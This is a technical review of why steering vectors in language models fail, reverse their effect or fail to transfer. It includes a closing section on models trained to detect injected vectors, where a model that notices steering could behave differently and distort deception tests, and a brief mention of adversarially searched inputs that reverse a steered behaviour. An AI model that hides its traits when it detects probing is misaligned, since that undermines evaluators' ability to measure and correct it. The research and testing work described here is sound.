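The answer format explained some of the variation, but in many datasets most of it remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues had made the matching answer A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No", to keep these differences out of the vector, but the vectors still steered more strongly towards some answers than others. The corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. If a vector had a slope of 2.5 for questions where A matched and −0.5 where B matched, its average slope of 1 would hide the negative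 slope. A tester can check for this by scoring each answer format separately.

### What the contrasting examples can predict

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the examples used to build the vector. They steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 with α = 1 on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

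Two properties of the examples predicted which datasets would steer reliably. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Suppose that activations had two entries, and compare two invented datasets of two pairs each:

| | Difference, pair 1 | Difference, pair 2 | Steering vector | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
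| Dataset A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| Dataset B | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

All four differences have the same length, about 3.2. In dataset B, the two differences mostly cancel, so the resulting vector is a third as long as the one from dataset A and matches neither pair well.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this cancellation by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. The ratio is 1 if all the differences are identical, and it grows as they disagree. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had equal length, these ratios would mean a directional agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25. The lengths varied by similar amounts relative to their average in all the datasets, so the unreliable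 vectors came from differences that disagreed in direction, not from greater variation in length.

The other predictor was d′, the gap between the two sets relative to the spread within them. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversed questions. Directional agreement and d′ were also correlated, so the results don't show which matters more.

It matters which direction is used to measure separation. Braun also trained two kinds of classifier to tell the sets apart, and both separated the examples almost completely, even for behaviours that steered poorly. He had 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can almost always separate its training points, even with random labels. Perfect separation of the training examples is therefore not evidence that a vector will work. The classifiers' d′ was still lower for the less steerable behaviours,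 though.

Better prompts didn't solve the problem. The vectors moved between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way under each of the seven prompt formats in the thesis. Different formats often failed on different questions, and for some pairs of formats the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated, so changing the format may change which questions go wrong without making the vector more reliable. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, and small or poor-quality datasets as another.

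### How strong the prediction is

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026) extends the comparison to six newer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the trait examples + total variance of the others)

|v| is the length of the steering vector, and the total variance adds up the variation in every entry of the activations, so the ratio, unlike d′, counts spread in every direction. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. It remained 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either differences between datasets or differences between layers. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82.

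A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. This helps decide which of many candidate vectors to test first, but the unexplained variation is large enough that a well-separated vector can still fail.

The researchers also tested why separation predicts success. They generated artificial activations by adding a known trait direction to a random mixture of other directions, then built a CAA vector from them. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction. The ratio had almost no correlation with how much the other directions overlapped (−0.01), and only a modest one with how many of them were active at once (−0.33). Good separation may therefore mean that the subtraction has found the right direction. However, the researchers built a right direction into the artificial data, and behaviours that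 steer badly may not have one.

### Why one study found no link

Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found effectively no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success. Unlike d′, their measure of separation ignored the spread within each set. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a d′ of 1, while a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, so the two measures can rank the same vectors in opposite orders. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, once as the gap between the two sets' activations and once as the gap between the sets' trait scores. We could learn little about the geometry of the activations from the second version.

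They also measured success differently. They used the average trait score that a judge gave the steered answers, without subtracting the baseline, so a behaviour the model already showed could score highly even if the vector was weak. The other studies measured the change in the model's preference between two answers, which can give different results from scoring free text.

Another possible reason is that the behaviours had little in common, ranging from capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) shows how much such differences can matter. It predicts steering success from the share of prompts for which a layer's token scores already give the right answer. Across groups of concepts that differed in size, prompt format and number of possible answers, the rank correlation between this share and steering success was 0.18, which was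 not statistically significant. Across 24 groups that each had two possible answers and a consistent format, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

We can't tell which of these differences produced the null result. Computing d′ for the 50 behaviours and comparing it with the rise in the judged trait score would help settle this. Until then, a low d′ is a good reason to expect reversed prompts, but a high d′ can't replace a gate, especially for free text.

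### Transfer to new prompts

Testing on held-out prompts helps catch a layer or strength that worked only by luck. It is less useful for showing whether the vector will work in a different setting, because held-out prompts usually come from the same source as the prompts used to build the vector.

Tan and colleagues added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and then applied vectors they had built without these instructions. Behaviours that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the changed ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were weaker on average, particularly in Qwen.

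The share of the effect that survived was measured by dividing the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector built in the new setting. For example, a slope of 1.5 for the transferred vector and 2 for the new one gives 0.75. Transfer tended to be worse when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama 2 and −0.46 in Qwen). Even a weak link is inconvenient, because people often use steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

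Hao, Panda and colleagues (May 2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions in Llama 3 8B and 70B. At moderate strengths, the vectors increased the share of answers that matched the target behaviour on other questions from the same collection. The researchers then wrote 540 new questions covering nine behaviours, meant to resemble what people would ask a deployed model. Half asked for a choice between two options, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Steering made no obvious difference on these new questions.

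The study changed the scoring method along with the questions, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the new prompts. The multiple-choice test counted answers, while the new test multiplied a judge's scores for behaviour and coherence. A vector could therefore increase the behaviour without raising the combined score if it also made the text less coherent. The judge was Llama 3 70B, also one of the models tested. The study is good evidence that passing a multiple-choice test doesn't guarantee an effect on realistic questions, but it doesn't show that the vectors had no effect on behaviour.

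Performance improved little beyond about 80 to 100 examples, close to the number at which Braun's vectors stabilised. More examples of the same kind can't make up for a kind of prompt missing from the dataset.

People can also design prompts that defeat a vector. Hao and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find inputs that reversed the steered behaviour. They consider such inputs unlikely to occur naturally, but someone trying to get around a vector could look for them.

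### Transfer to other models

A vector built in one model generally can't be added to another, because the models differ in the number of dimensions and in what each direction represents. The tester has to build a new vector for each model, and a behaviour that steers well in one may not steer well in the next.

Datasets and concepts that steer well in one model often steer well in another. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the steerability of their datasets in Llama 2 and in Qwen, which fell to 0.59 when the prompts were changed. They conclude that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that a score computed on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted how well concepts would steer in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For concepts that have a one-token answer, a tester could therefore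 screen on a small model first.

Other steering methods transfer less well. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and DoLa, which adjusts token scores by comparing layers, and found all three "extremely brittle across models and tasks". None of these is CAA, but the finding is a reason to run a new gate for each model.

Model size may also matter. Hao and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about the same peak effect as the 8-billion-parameter one but stayed coherent at higher coefficients. They attribute this to more robust representations in larger models. However, they compared the models at equal raw coefficients, and the same coefficient may be a weaker intervention in the larger model.

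The larger model wrote more coherent text under steering but lost more accuracy on MMLU's academic questions. With vectors from 89 examples and a coefficient of 2, it scored 8.4% below its baseline, while the smaller model scored 3.7% above its own. With a single example, the larger model lost 60.0% and the smaller one lost 30.7%. A coherence check alone would have overstated the larger model's robustness.

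### Vectors that detect a trait but steer against it

In the cases so far, the vector works on average but fails on some prompts. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes vectors that reliably have the opposite of the intended effect on average. Activations from text that shows the trait extend further along the vector than activations from text that doesn't, so the vector detects the trait correctly. But adding the vector weakens the trait, and subtracting it strengthens the trait.

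Such vectors have been found in individual attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen gave a random trait example a higher projection than a random opposite example 97% of the time, but the trait score fell steadily as the steering coefficient rose.

An inverted vector has a clean effect in the wrong direction, so the tester can use it by reversing its sign. The sycophancy vector that lowered the larger Llama 2's score doesn't fit this pattern, because subtracting it lowered the score too.

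#### A geometric test for the sign

To find the sign without generating or judging any text, Torop and colleagues look at how steering one head affects the heads in later layers that also detect the trait:

1. Steer the candidate head at several positive and negative coefficients while the model reads questions related to the trait.
2. At the last token of each question, measure how far the output of each later head moves along that head's own trait vector.
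3. Divide the average movement by the standard deviation of that head's unsteered projections across questions.
4. Fit a line to these values against the coefficient, and average the slopes over all the later heads. The result is the "spoof score".

Suppose that a later head's projections have a standard deviation of 2. Steering with the candidate at a coefficient of 2 lowers them by 1 on average, and a coefficient of −2 raises them by 1. Dividing these changes by the standard deviation gives −0.5 and +0.5, so the slope is −0.25. The negative slope means that adding the vector makes this head respond as if the trait were weaker. If the average slope over all the later heads is also negative, the test labels the candidate as inverted.

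The researchers tried the test on 45 inverted vectors and 45 ordinary ones, and the sign of the score classified 81% of them correctly. They had chosen the vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, so the accuracy would probably be lower for typical heads. For the same reason, the sample can't be used to estimate how common inversion is.

The test was still useful in practice. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced, steers the heads that best detect a trait, on the assumption that they all push in the same direction. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for every head with a negative spoof score. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. The gains were measured on free-text answers scored by a judge, which makes them more convincing than the multiple-choice results alone.

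Torop and colleagues treat the later heads' response as a sign of inversion, not an explanation for it. They also steered attention heads instead of the residual stream, so the test may need changes before it works for ordinary CAA vectors. A tester who steers in both directions during the sweep would notice an inverted vector without this test. The corrected vector should then go through the gate on new prompts, because choosing its sign after seeing the results is another kind of tuning.

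### Models that notice the vector

Researchers sometimes steer a model towards a trait to study how a model with that trait would behave. This assumes that the model can't tell that someone has changed its activations. *Steering Awareness* (November 2025) shows that training can teach a model to detect such changes.

The researchers fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector had been added and to name its concept. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors, named the right concept in 71.2% of cases, and never reported a vector when there was none. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. Before this training, the models detected 0% to 8.1%.

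Detection depended on the vector's direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected vectors from a logistic-regression probe 91% of the time. These pointed in much the same direction as the mean-difference vectors from training. It detected vectors from PCA, which pointed in different directions, 1% of the time. It correctly rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length.

Noticing the vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often than before the training. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that the untrained models often produced garbled text at high strengths, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%. It raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5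 32B complied with from 1% to 23%, even without steering.

Evidence that models notice steering vectors without special training is mixed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Steering made "Yes" more likely, but it did the same for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the model was just more inclined to say yes. The researchers note that larger models may differ. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reports that models can detect earlier injections without fine-tuning. The bias towards "Yes" can't fully explain the results in *Steering Awareness*, where the models also had to name the injected concept.

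There is little reason to think that awareness of steering has distorted ordinary gates for current small open models. The risk is greater for a model that has learned to recognise steering, whether by design or as a side effect of other training. If such a model behaves differently when it notices a vector, a test that steers it towards deception would measure both the deception and the model's reaction to being steered. The result would be a poor guide to a model that is deceptive without steering.

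A matched random control wouldn't separate these effects, because the trained models mostly ignored random vectors and reported meaningful ones. A better control would be a vector of the same length for an unrelated concept, such as London, because the model would be about as likely to notice it. If the London vector changed the deception score as much as the deception vector did, the tester couldn't attribute the change to deception.
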